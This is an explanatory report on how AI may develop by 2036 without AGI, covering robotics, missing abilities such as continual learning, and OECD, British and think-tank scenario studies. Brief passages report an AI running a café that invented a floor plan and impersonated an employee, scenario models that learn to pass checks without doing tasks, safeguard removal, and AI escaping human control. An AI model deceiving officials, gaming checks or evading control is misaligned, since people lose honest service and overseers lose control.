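Robots already have most of the abilities they need for warehouse work, so the main questions are cost and construction time. Rivière and Denain estimate the market's growth at 15–20% a year, which would make it two to two and a half times as large in five years. By the early 2030s, robots will probably do most of the picking and carrying in large new warehouses, with a few people handling awkward items. Factory jobs at a fixed station should follow. The Chinese battery maker CATL already claims 99% reliability for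 humanoids that plug connectors into battery packs. Robots will take longer to spread to building sites because the sites change every day.

Driverless taxis could be common in most large American cities by the early 2030s while people still do almost all the driving. Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, a rate of 200 million a year, while Americans drive about 3 trillion a year. In California, Waymo's mileage nearly doubled in a year and its rides in September were up by half. If its national mileage grew 50% a year, it would account for about 0.03% of American driving in late 2030 and 0.4% in late 2036. If it doubled every year, it would account for 0.1% and 7%. Other companies would add to this, but most journeys would not be driverless within ten years without extraordinary growth.

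Homes are the hardest to predict because no two are alike and robots are still bad at adapting to new places, a weakness that is likely to persist without AGI. By the early 2030s, a robot could plausibly fold most of the washing and pick things up off the floor, especially if it can call a remote operator as Waymo's cars do. At 95% success per garment, a load of 40 would leave about two for someone else to fold. Many families might accept that, but they might not want a stranger seeing their home through the robot's cameras. Cooking a meal from scratch in an unfamiliar kitchen seems much less likely.

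Few households would own such a robot at first. In October 2025, 23 forecasters answering Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) expected about 3.5 million humanoids to be sold for domestic work before 2031, or roughly one for every 600 households in the world.

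## Which abilities are most likely to be missing still?

If nobody has built AGI by late 2036, AI must still lack something that a lot of cognitive work requires. Sceptics most often name continual learning, learning from few examples, judgement on work that nobody can check quickly, and coping with novelty. These abilities overlap, so progress on one would probably help with the others.

It is hard to say exactly what is missing. In *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (Second Thoughts, 2025), the programmer Steve Newman suggests memory, judgement and insight, but says he doesn't know.

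### Learning on the job

A system with continual learning would gain lasting skills and knowledge as people used it. Current models can't do this because developers freeze their parameters before release. If a user corrects a model on Monday, the model may be able to look up a note about the correction on Tuesday, but its parameters won't have changed.

Developers can't just leave the training running, because a neural network stores what it knows across all its parameters, and adjusting them to teach it something new tends to overwrite something old. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026), they first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it may be worse in larger language models. The human brain seems to avoid it by dividing the work between the hippocampus, which stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly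 separate, and the neocortex, which changes slowly.

AI companies have several ways around the problem. They can mix old training material with the new, or train a small set of extra parameters and leave the originals unchanged, which works for minor updates but not for a whole new trade. They can also enlarge the context window, the text a model can take into account at once. Several models have windows of one to two million tokens. At 300 tokens a minute, the rate 80,000 Hours uses for human thinking, two million tokens would hold about 111 hours of thought, or nearly three working weeks. That is enough for many tasks but much less than the experience an employee gains in a year, and Newman points out that longer windows are very expensive.

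The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has done a lot to popularise the idea that this gap is holding AI back. In a June 2025 essay, Patel (2025) argued that large companies weren't transforming their work with language models because it was hard to get humanlike labour out of them, not because managers resisted change. Six months later, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) predicted gradual progress instead of a single breakthrough, and said human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. Patel still expects AGI within a decade or two.

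Others expected continual learning to be solved sooner. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that it might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. By October 2026, frontier models still lacked the ability.

Google has tried a design called Nested Learning, in which some parameters change quickly to take in new information and others change slowly to protect old knowledge. Its test model forgot less than standard models, but it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, roughly a thousandth of what a frontier model is thought to have. Google also didn't test whether it could learn new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that he doesn't consider it a breakthrough. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia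 Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, though he co-founded a company that depends on this being true.

Even a working solution might not be released for a while. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has pointed out that safety tests done before release may no longer be valid if a model keeps changing afterwards.

AI may also be able to do without this ability. The researcher Nathan Lambert thinks that scaling up today's systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning, and the recent history of coding agents gives him some support. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, complained that models kept misunderstanding his unusual code because they remembered the typical ways of writing it (quoted in Willison, 2025). He thought it would take a decade to make agents work. By February 2026, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December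 and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin could find no progress on continual learning during those months. As far as he could tell, models had simply become reliable enough at each step to finish long jobs. Karpathy's change of mind was about coding agents, though, and someone could agree with him and still think AGI is a long way off.

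### Learning from few examples

AI usually needs far more practice than a person to learn the same thing. Newman compares a teenager, who learns to drive in under 100 hours, with Waymo's cars, which have logged millions. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), a post that puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below 0.1%, compares human and AI practice at the video game StarCraft II. Google DeepMind's AlphaStar played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself to reach the top league. A professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have had only 23 years of practice, about 1/2,600 as much.

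These comparisons are a little unfair because the teenager has already spent 16 years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do, and was born with some of that ability through evolution.

A company also has to pay for an AI's practice only once, because it can copy the trained AI. If an AI needs 2,600 times as much practice as a person to learn a skill, but 100,000 copies use that skill, the practice per copy is about a fortieth of what a person would need.

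Copying helps much less with skills that only one workplace needs. Patel describes a biologist whose work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thinks this misses the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and it isn't worth building a separate training programme for every small task in each laboratory. A person can learn hundreds of such tasks, each from a few words of explanation.

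Patel also thinks AI companies' behaviour reveals what they expect. They pay for huge numbers of practice environments that teach models to use Excel or a web browser. He argues that this would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job, and that if they can't, AGI is not imminent. But a company might well teach its model Excel just because customers will pay for that this year, whatever it expects to happen in three years.

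Newman doubts that examples in a prompt can teach a model a truly new idea. He suspects they mostly get it to use something it already learned in training. His evidence was that models struggled with ARC-AGI puzzles, but this is now much weaker evidence because GPT-6 Astra has done well on ARC-AGI-3.

Yann LeCun objects to how language models learn. In a March 2026 paper described in The Indian Express article *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, he, Emmanuel Dupoux and Jitendra Malik distinguish learning by observation from learning by action. They class text prediction as observation, which finds patterns well but can't separate causes from correlations. Learning by action can separate them but needs enormous amounts of trial and error. They propose a third component that would switch between the two.

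Frontier models already learn partly by observation and partly by trial, because reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The paper argues that engineers have to arrange this in advance, whereas a toddler switches between watching and trying without help. LeCun now disagrees with the optimists more about method than timing. According to 80,000 Hours, he said in 2025 that AGI might be only "several years" away.

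### Work that nobody can score quickly

Reinforcement learning can improve a model only where something can score its attempts and some attempts score better than others. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing. A pass-or-fail result contains at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. If the model passes once in 100 attempts, a result contains about 0.08 bits on average.

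Long tasks make this much worse. One machine can produce 144 results a day if a programming exercise takes ten minutes to attempt and test, but only 12 a year if a project takes a month. Companies can run thousands of attempts in parallel only if they can copy the starting situation exactly, which is easy for a computer program but impossible for a negotiation with a particular supplier.

Wiblin reports that the amount of feedback available seems to be the best single predictor of where AI improves fastest. AI has succeeded at programming partly because code can be scored, but also because companies have worked especially hard on a skill that sells well and helps them build the next model.

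Benjamin Todd replies in his 80,000 Hours essay that even business strategy and writing offer some feedback, although using it takes longer and costs more. Recognising a good plan is often easier than producing one, so AI can grade other AI's work. But a grader with no data on how such plans turn out will probably reward plans that merely sound good.

Wiblin's July 2026 review covers the best attempts to measure performance on this kind of work.

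| Test | Earlier result | Result in mid-2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPval: well-defined computer tasks from 44 occupations | Best models beat experienced professionals about 40% of the time | Graders preferred the professional to Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time |
| Vending-Bench 2: running a simulated vending business with $500 | About $1,000 at the end | About $10,000, while a good human player might make over $60,000 |
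| AA-Briefcase: a month of office work with messy files | None | Fable 5 met every requirement in about 3% of tasks |

The GDPval improvement is partly uncertain because people graded the first results and AI graded the later ones. Still, AI clearly does best when someone has already defined the task and worst when it has to work out what matters.

The company Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a real café in Stockholm. The AI hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and usually ordered the food when needed. It also bought 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them, invented a floor plan for an official application, and impersonated an employee while seeking an alcohol licence. In two months, the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Many cafés run by people fail too, so the loss alone proves little. Another AI managed a San Francisco shop fairly well from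 day to day but did almost no long-term strategic planning.

### Coping with novelty

Sceptics use "novelty" to mean both having new ideas and dealing with unfamiliar situations. The claim that AI can't have new ideas has become harder to defend. In November 2025, *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* asked why language models had not produced one correct new idea in any academic field. Six months later, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances between points.

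According to Wiblin, the model disproved the conjecture by listing possible approaches, working through them until only one was left, and then using a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. One mathematician had started down the same path but gave up because it was so laborious. Wiblin would have been more impressed by a sudden insight that changed how people saw the problem, but he acknowledges that mathematicians rarely work that way either.

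AI still handles unfamiliar situations poorly. Some top StarCraft players think AlphaStar's success levelled off because they played it repeatedly and learned to beat it, while its play stayed the same. Thane Ruthenis, whose pessimistic forecast 80,000 Hours lists among the best sceptical articles, argued more generally in early 2025 that language models solve problems by fitting them to a growing stock of templates, whereas people can build a new mental model of a problem and keep correcting it. He expected reinforcement learning to make AI reliable at particular tasks but not outside them.

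The mathematical results of 2026 are hard to explain as template-matching, unless "template" is defined so broadly that it loses its meaning. But the results don't refute his forecast about other work, because mathematics is unusually easy to check.

### How much carries over from checkable work?

Todd's case against rapid progress assumes that AI will stay poor at long, messy work even if it masters mathematics and programming. Whether this is right depends on how much AI improves at other work when it is trained on tasks whose answers can be checked.

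There is some evidence that reasoning skills carry over to kinds of tasks a model wasn't trained on. OpenAI's o1 got better at legal reasoning although OpenAI doesn't seem to have trained it for that, and METR found similar rates of improvement on tidier and messier tasks. Habits such as noticing a contradiction or going back to try another approach should be useful in almost any field.

However, better results on office work don't show that skills carry over, because companies now train models directly on office work. A proper experiment would be to give one of two copies of a model a lot of extra training in mathematics and code, then compare them on work that neither had practised. Wiblin knows of no published result of this kind, though he thinks AI companies may have their own. He also says no existing test can show whether the gap between clean and messy tasks is growing or shrinking.

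It seems most likely that some skill carries over from one kind of work to another, but not yet enough for AI to run a project or a small business unaided. A model may learn from mathematics how to pursue a plan without learning which plan a nervous client will accept.

People develop that kind of judgement from very few clear results. A manager may see only a few dozen large projects in a career, most of which never get a clear verdict, and so has to learn a lot from each one. An AI that learned this efficiently and remembered what it learned could probably acquire judgement in the same way. If AGI has still not been reached in 2036, efficient learning from experience is therefore the ability most likely to be missing. People would notice its absence mainly as poor judgement on long projects.

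### What a gap does to a whole job

A missing ability can limit the value of all the others. If AI makes a share *p* of a job *k* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*) times as fast. This is Amdahl's law. If coding is half of a programmer's job and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole job becomes 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast.

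If AI does a share *p* of a job ten times as fast, the whole job takes 1 − 0.9*p* of its original time. To make the whole job five times as fast, that fraction must be 0.2, so AI must speed up about 89% of the job.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Whole job, if that share is ten times faster | Whole job, if that share takes no time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 times as fast | 2 times |
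| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 89% | 5 times | 9 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

If a fifth of a job depends on something AI can't do, AI can make the job at most five times as fast, however good it gets at the rest. Time spent instructing AI and checking its work also limits the gain. If people spend six minutes on this for each hour of work that AI takes over, that work can get at most ten times as fast.

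The formula assumes that the job stays the same, which it usually won't. Anthropic said in mid-2026 that each employee was shipping eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. Wiblin doubts that this speeds up research nearly as much, because the more code a team has, the less useful extra code becomes. But when code is easier to produce, projects that nobody would have started before can become worthwhile.

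### Assistants or services?

In Todd's pessimistic scenario, AI becomes a brilliant assistant, but people still choose the goals, explain the context and decide whether the result is good enough.

In 2019, Eric Drexler described another possibility, which he called Comprehensive AI Services. AI development might lead to a growing collection of specialised systems instead of one general agent. Each system would provide a limited service, and some would help build new ones. One might read contracts, another plan deliveries, and a third divide a project among the others.

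If such services covered nearly all cognitive work, many people would call the collection AGI, although it wouldn't meet Metaculus's criteria, which require a single system. If AGI is not reached within ten years, such services would still have important gaps.

Patel mentions a related idea from the researcher Beren Millidge, in which specialised agents learn on the job and then bring what they learned back to a central model. Newman is sceptical because training one copy as an accountant and another as a therapist would change their parameters in different directions, and combining them might not work. Each copy would also know its clients' secrets. He adds that large projects don't divide neatly. A programmer who writes one part of a system often learns something that changes the plan for the rest, and that knowledge is lost if a separate agent writes the part and then forgets what it learned.

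Several observations could show which of these worlds is arriving.

| What to watch | Assistants that people direct | Services that cover most tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human hours per finished project | Fall, then level off | Keep falling as companies add services |
| Cost of teaching AI a task that one workplace needs | Stays too high for small tasks | Falls to a few examples and an hour or two |
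| Main cause of failed projects | Misunderstood goals and lost context between tasks | Mistakes within particular tasks |
| Businesses run by AI | Need regular rescue by people | Do about as well as ordinary small businesses |

Current evidence fits the assistants better. The café needed rescuing, and OpenAI's agents still need help with most of the company's longer research tasks. Services should appear first in work that many companies do the same way and can check easily, such as processing invoices or testing software. The biologist with the slides would probably have to wait much longer for one.

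## What do government scenario studies describe for 2030?

Governments have to plan without knowing how AI will develop, so some use scenarios, which describe several possible futures without ranking them by likelihood. Two official studies from 2026 do this for AI in 2030, and a European think tank has written a more detailed story. All three include futures in which AI stays well short of AGI. Scenarios aren't predictions, but some of the figures and dates in these are already out of date.

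### Four paths from the OECD

For the OECD's study, published in February 2026, Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the research literature and interviewed nine experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They used information available up to October 2025 and revised the scenarios after comments from a larger expert group. The OECD offers the study as a baseline for analysing later developments, but as a working paper it doesn't represent the OECD's official view.

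- Progress stalls. The best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025, but they are easier to use and more products include them.
- Progress slows. AI does well-scoped computer work that would take a person hours or days. People still define the tasks, supply the context and review important decisions.
- Progress continues. AI completes many month-long professional projects on a computer, within limits that people set. Very large context windows, databases of key facts and regular retraining partly make up for its inability to learn continuously.
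- Progress accelerates. AI matches or surpasses people in most or all cognitive abilities. Assuming no AGI by 2036 rules this scenario out.

Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities for the four scenarios because they think the evidence is too weak to dismiss any of them. The experts they interviewed mostly expected an outcome between "slows" and "continues", but all of them thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible. Some doubted that AI would match people even within decades.

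The study compares each scenario with an earlier technology. Passenger aircraft got much faster between 1930 and 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. Antibiotic discovery slowed after the 1960s, when researchers had already found the antibiotics that were easy to find with existing methods. The precedent for the "continues" scenario is Moore's law, under which the computing power of chips doubled about every two years for five decades.

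Hobbs and colleagues quantified the scenarios by starting from METR's figures, in several fields, for the longest task that AI completed in half of its attempts and how quickly that length was doubling. In software, GPT-5 reached 137 minutes, and the length was doubling every seven months. (One passage gives 217 minutes, apparently a misreading of 2 hours 17 minutes.) In "stalls", the length doubles once more and then stops growing. In "slows", each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. In "continues", the pace doesn't change.

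The table gives the results for mid-2030. The scores use the OECD's five-point scale, on which 5 is human level, and the task lengths are those at which AI succeeds 50% of the time.

| Ability or task | Stalls | Slows | Continues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Problem-solving | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 |
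| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Handling objects | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Software engineering | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days |
| Hard mathematics problems | 3 hours | 17 days | Over a month |
| Using a computer | 3 minutes | 3 hours | Over a month |
| Controlling a simulated robot arm | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 2 days |
| Driving without human intervention | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day |

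The figures for using a computer range from three minutes to over a month because the starting point was under two minutes and the doubling time was only four months. They therefore depend almost entirely on the assumed pace of progress. The doubling time for driving was 20 months, so the three scenarios are closer together.

The date for the "accelerates" scenario is just as sensitive to assumptions. Hobbs and colleagues assumed that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, a figure they call "relatively arbitrary". With 30% the scenario would arrive in 2027, and with 3% in 2034. Even with no acceleration, it could arrive by 2037. The 10% curve shouldn't be taken literally, because its doubling times (seven months, then 6.3, then 5.7 and so on) can never add up to more than 70 months, which makes the time horizon infinite in 2031.

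### Six ways to be uneven

The main scenarios assume that AI's abilities keep improving at roughly their present relative rates. Hobbs and colleagues therefore added variants in which some abilities get ahead or fall behind. In six of these variants, AI does not reach AGI.

| Variant | Starting scenario | Changed scores | What the AI is like |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow tool | Stalls | Problem-solving 3, not 2 | Strong at proofs, code or supporting a diagnosis, but unable to link tasks into a project |
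| Simple agents | Stalls | Metacognition 3, not 2 | Does simple computer errands with acceptable reliability, and harder jobs in software |
| Simple robots | Slows | Both robot scores 3, not 2 | Carries out multi-step physical tasks despite clutter or changes in light and weather |
| Socially limited | Slows | Social interaction 2, not 3 | Analyses a written account of a quarrel well, but copes badly with a live group |
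| Forgetful | Continues | Memory 3, not 4; problem-solving 3, not 4; social interaction 2, not 3 | Creative and good at long tasks, unless it has to retain something new |
| Digital-only | Continues | Vision 3, not 4; both robot scores 2, not 3 | Does month-long computer projects but very little physical work |

The "Forgetful" variant is the most relevant if AI still can't learn efficiently from experience in 2036. Hobbs and colleagues lowered three scores in it because they think dealing with people and advanced problem-solving depend on remembering context.

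Mathematics is a partial exception, presumably because a precisely stated problem needs little remembered context, unlike most office projects. An AI with a weak memory could therefore be superhuman in mathematics but bad at managing projects, and a single score of 3 for problem-solving does not show that difference.

### What has happened to the OECD's figures

In the OECD's "stalls" scenario, the time horizon for software tasks in 2030 is four hours. METR's measurements had passed that by late 2025, before the OECD published its scenarios in February 2026. The Government Office for Science cites a METR figure of about 12 hours for that month.

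A "day" in the study means 24 hours of work. An annex defines a month as 43,830 minutes, which is about 30 days of 24 hours. The software figures also work only with 24-hour days, since eight doublings of 137 minutes come to 35,072 minutes, or about 24 such days. The two days in "slows" therefore mean at least 48 hours of human work, or six ordinary working days, and the 24 days in "continues" mean about three and a half months of full-time work.

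Nobody knows whether AI had already outpaced the "slows" scenario by September 2026, because METR's original tasks are at most 16 hours long. Someone who assumed eight-hour days would read two days as 16 hours and conclude, without enough evidence, that it had.

The 50% time horizon can be roughly estimated from the 80% horizon, which Hobbs and colleagues say is typically a fifth to a tenth as long. The best 80% horizon in May 2026 was 3.1 hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of between 15 and 31 hours. If the 50% horizon kept doubling every four months, it passed 48 hours some time between July and the end of November. If it doubles only every 14 months, it will pass 48 hours between early 2027 and spring 2028. Either way, AI looks likely to reach the figure for 2030 at least two years early.

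Progress in software has even been faster than in the "continues" scenario. If the time horizon had doubled every seven months from October 2025, it would have reached 12 hours in early 2027, about a year later than it did. Changes in METR's method account for perhaps three months of that difference, if they raised the recent results by as much as they raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

One expected cause of a slowdown has also not led to one so far. Hobbs and colleagues cited an estimate that, from 2026, the compute used to train models to reason could grow no faster than total training compute. That may well have happened, but progress on software tasks didn't slow that year.

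All this rules out a plateau at the 2025 level in software, and the same is true in mathematics. The "stalls" scenario allows for some university-level mathematics, and the "slows" scenario allows for the reasoning of a researcher. By autumn 2026, AI had reached a researcher's level, at least on precisely stated problems.

It doesn't rule out a later plateau. Hobbs and colleagues mention that AI could improve quickly until 2027 and then stop improving. Results in software and mathematics are also weak evidence about social skills or robots, which are scored separately.

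The written description of the "slows" scenario has proved much more accurate than its numbers. It says that people define the tasks, provide the context and check important decisions, while AI struggles to learn new skills after release. That still fairly describes most office work with AI in late 2026. Even OpenAI's agents need help with most of the company's longer research tasks. For 2030, "slows" would be a reasonable minimum to expect in software and mathematics, and "stalls" in continual learning and physical work.

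### The British scenarios

The Government Office for Science published its scenarios in June 2026, eight months after the OECD study's evidence ends. Its staff combined six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job displacement and international cooperation. The scenarios leave out any action by the British government so that officials can test policies against them. The office didn't estimate how likely each scenario is.

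| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Job displacement | What happens by 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 1 | Progress slows and AI adds little to economic growth |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 3 | Progress slows, but cheap open models spread widely, as does their misuse |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 2 | AI can do most remote work, but people stay involved and new jobs appear |
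| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 | AI has the same abilities, but companies replace many office workers |
| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | 5 | AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and escapes human control |

None of the five is a standstill. Even a capability score of 1 means AI that is substantially better than it was in mid-2026.

The five scenarios are based on three capability trajectories, which an annex describes. In Trajectory 1, the slowest, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation, where it completes tasks that would take an experienced person days. It navigates well-known apps and websites, matches a competent human assistant on well-scoped tasks, and can deal with people and services on a user's behalf. Groups of agents plan work, divide it up and check each other's results.

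Skilled people are still better than AI at strategy, setting goals, negotiating, building relationships and making sensitive judgements. AI can adapt in basic ways while in use, but it is poor at retaining new skills and occasionally needs a person to step in. Robots do precise, repetitive work in places like factories, where little changes.

In Trajectory 2, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can do most of what a remote worker does, including projects that would take an experienced person a month or longer. It improves with experience by storing knowledge and through fairly regular automated retraining. Its agents can hold email conversations with colleagues and maintain working relationships. Robots handle some tasks in changing surroundings but are still uncommon outside industry.

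Whether Trajectory 2 counts as AGI depends on the definition. The study's glossary defines AGI as "human-level or higher performance across most cognitive tasks", which Trajectory 2 arguably achieves. It falls a little short of a definition that requires nearly all cognitive tasks. Only Trajectory 1 clearly fits a decade without AGI, at least up to 2030. The Government Office for Science advises policymakers not to dwell on the threshold, because AI could transform society well before reaching it.

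Trajectory 1 already looks too cautious in places. It describes AI that supports scientific advances but has limited ability to produce new insights, and AI far outperforms experts in mathematics only in Trajectory 2. Yet within five months of publication, AI had proved several famous conjectures. Waymo's cars also work on public streets, which are much less predictable than a factory. But the weaknesses Trajectory 1 describes in strategy, lasting learning and open-ended work still match the evidence.

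### The same AI with different results

The British scenarios come in pairs in which AI has the same abilities but the outcomes differ greatly. In Augmented Growth, companies mostly use AI to produce more, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, AI is equally capable, but unemployment rises to recession levels and only half of the workers AI replaces find new jobs. Laws, customs, the supply of computing power and employers' choices account for the difference. Even an accurate forecast of AI's abilities in 2036 would therefore leave much about daily life uncertain.

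The study also finds that AI could keep gaining abilities through better integration, even if progress slowed significantly. An unchanged model can do more if a company connects it to the right files, gives it a way to test its work and sends doubtful cases to a person. In Slow Burn, a market correction in 2028 pushes developers to focus on this kind of work, turning existing models into products. In the OECD's "simple agents" variant, developers also improve agents mainly by getting more out of existing language models.

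Jets are a useful comparison. They didn't get faster after 1960, but flying became far cheaper and more common, which changed people's lives more than another 100 knots of speed would have.

The study gives only short outlooks for the years after 2030. In Slow Burn, AI's economic legacy could resemble that of information technology in the 1990s if the obstacles to adoption persist. If reliability and public trust improve, productivity and job losses could rise later. In Augmented Growth, the economy could expand by as much as a third over the 2030s, or about 3% a year. The Government Office for Science warns that a long slow period could leave institutions unprepared for a sudden breakthrough.

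Britain's Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the scenarios for its own planning. It assumed AI would become advanced and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. This is a sensible way to find out what would strain a health service most. But it leaves out both scenarios in which AI progress slows, so the exercise can't show what happens if the department plans for AI abilities that don't arrive.

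### A plateau that hasn't come

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios as dated stories, each with two endings. In "Plateau", which begins in mid-2025, AI companies run short of good data, and synthetic data proves expensive and ineffective. Reinforcement learning works only on tasks that have an automatic checker, and even there models often learn to pass the check without doing the task. Investors lose patience with the AI companies.

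In this scenario, developers train small models to imitate large ones, a technique called distillation, so that good models can run on phones and laptops. Local groups adapt these models to their own languages and needs, and AI becomes less spectacular but cheaper and more personal.

| Date in the story | Step | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2025 | A European company almost matches the American and Chinese leaders | Failed: the leading models are still American, and the strongest open ones are mostly Chinese |
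| Mid-2026 | Coding agents are routine in software teams | Happened |
| During 2026 | Funding for large data centres dries up | Failed: the largest cloud companies' capital spending was still growing about 1.5-fold a year |
| Late 2026 | AI's abilities level off | Failed: mathematics and programming advanced quickly |
| Late 2026 | Small, capable models run on personal devices | Partly: open models are only months behind closed ones, but the strongest are too big for a laptop |

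Both endings start in 2027 with a last, enormous training run. In one, the run brings only modest gains. AI share prices collapse and many start-ups close, but people keep using the tools they have. Doctors learn to cross-check AI diagnoses, scheduling assistants come with fixed safeguards against double-booking, and by 2029 AI is an ordinary part of life.

In the other ending, the run succeeds, and a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download. By December 2027, a research group has removed that model's safeguards. Waves of automated hacking follow, even though AGI has not been reached, and small companies and local governments suffer most.

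The failed dates are stronger evidence against CFG's timetable than against its explanation. Data could still run short, checkers can still be tricked, and investment could still collapse if revenue is lower than expected. The models in the story confidently give false answers, such as that bowling balls float. If the plateau began in 2029 or 2030 instead, it would start from much more capable models.

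### How much the agreement is worth

In the slower-progress scenarios of all three studies, AI does best on tasks whose results a program can check. It does worst on long, open-ended work, and it retains new skills poorly. People still choose the goals and check what matters, while existing AI abilities become cheaper and more widely used. In the OECD and British studies, robots also remain mostly in controlled places.

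The three studies are not fully independent, so their agreement is closer to one informed opinion than to three. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD study, also advised on the other two, and his co-author Dexter Docherty contributed to CFG's. Both official studies draw on METR's time horizons, and some of their descriptions are nearly the same, such as that of AI that can keep up a persona and has a basic understanding of people.

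The studies differ most on when a slowdown would begin. In the OECD's slower scenarios it starts soon after 2025, and in CFG's scenario AI levels off by late 2026, so both can already be checked against events. In the two slower British scenarios, progress slows only after 2028. That later date makes them the most plausible of the slow paths, but nobody can test them yet.

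## How accurate have earlier forecasts of this kind been?

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Kokotajlo listed what to expect by 2040 without very powerful AGI. His list is close to a forecast for 2036 without AGI. He wanted to describe a future so ordinary that people would be foolish not to plan for it. About five and a half of the list's 19 years have passed, and events have already tested parts of it.

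### A list for 2040, checked in 2026

| What Kokotajlo expected by 2040 | Position in late 2026 | Mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training runs with 100,000 times the compute of GPT-3 | Probably a little over 1,000 times | Not reached |
| Models as far ahead of GPT-3 as GPT-3 was ahead of GPT-1 | Almost certainly further ahead | Reached |
| Models of GPT-3's size, but better, that are cheap enough to offer free | Free chatbots are far better than GPT-3 | Reached |
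| A billion people talking to chatbots every day | Over a billion a week | Partly reached |
| Driverless cars, perhaps only in certain areas at first | Taxi services in some American cities | Partly reached |
| A household robot for under $50,000 that can load a dishwasher, climb stairs and open doors | Robots still fail at most household tasks | Not reached |

"Not reached" doesn't mean that Kokotajlo was wrong, since the list has more than 13 years to run.

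GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Epoch AI's figures imply about 10^26 for the largest models of 2025, and another year of growth at the usual rate would bring that to somewhat over 1,000 times GPT-3's compute. Kokotajlo's figure for 2040 is nearly 100 times higher still. Reaching it would take a little over three more years if training compute grew fourfold a year, or five if it grew 2.5-fold, so it could happen around 2030 or 2031.

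The improvement he expected came much sooner, with about a hundredth of the compute he thought it would take. He had allowed for better data and a somewhat better architecture, but not for training models to reason.

Companies count chatbot users in different ways, so their figures should be compared with care. ChatGPT was approaching a billion weekly users in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026), and had passed that number by autumn, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*. Google also claims a billion users for Gemini, but those are monthly users, and many of them presumably use ChatGPT too.

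None of these figures is a count of daily users. *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026), a Russian article on web traffic, gives ChatGPT 1.2 billion weekly users and 61.35 billion visits in September. That is about two billion visits a day, which could come from a billion people visiting twice or 400 million visiting five times. For ChatGPT alone to have a billion daily users, 83% of its weekly users would have to use it on any given day. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use it more often over time, so it may well reach a billion daily users within a few years.

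Kokotajlo was least sure about driverless cars. He wondered whether they might not arrive even by 2040, although Waymo had already opened its service in Phoenix. He did foresee that regulators might at first restrict where the cars could go. Rating this forecast "partly reached" is generous, because Waymo's cars now drive only about one mile for every 15,000 that Americans drive.

Several items are years ahead of schedule, but this is weaker evidence than it looks that Kokotajlo underestimated AI progress. He listed things he thought would probably happen by 2040, and something that will probably happen by a given date often happens well before it.

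### Mathematics came early

In August 2025, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours forecast that AI would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had saturated the benchmark by September 2026, so a result he expected to take about five years took 13 months. Todd already took short timelines seriously, but he writes that the pace still surprised him.

OpenAI was also too cautious, although it has good reason to promise a lot. In a 2025 statement, it expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was fairly confident of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. The statement is quoted by the blogger jessicata, who collects and checks predictions about AI every year. In May 2026, one of OpenAI's models disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances between points.

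Another entry in the same collection is a $1,000 bet on whether AI would produce any interesting mathematical research by the end of 2030. The two bettors both followed the subject closely and still disagreed about this in 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts were also too slow, both about the Millennium Prize problems and about time horizons in software.

Todd, OpenAI and the expert panel all failed to predict that AI would become very good at mathematics in 2026, so their errors are closer to one failure than to three separate ones.

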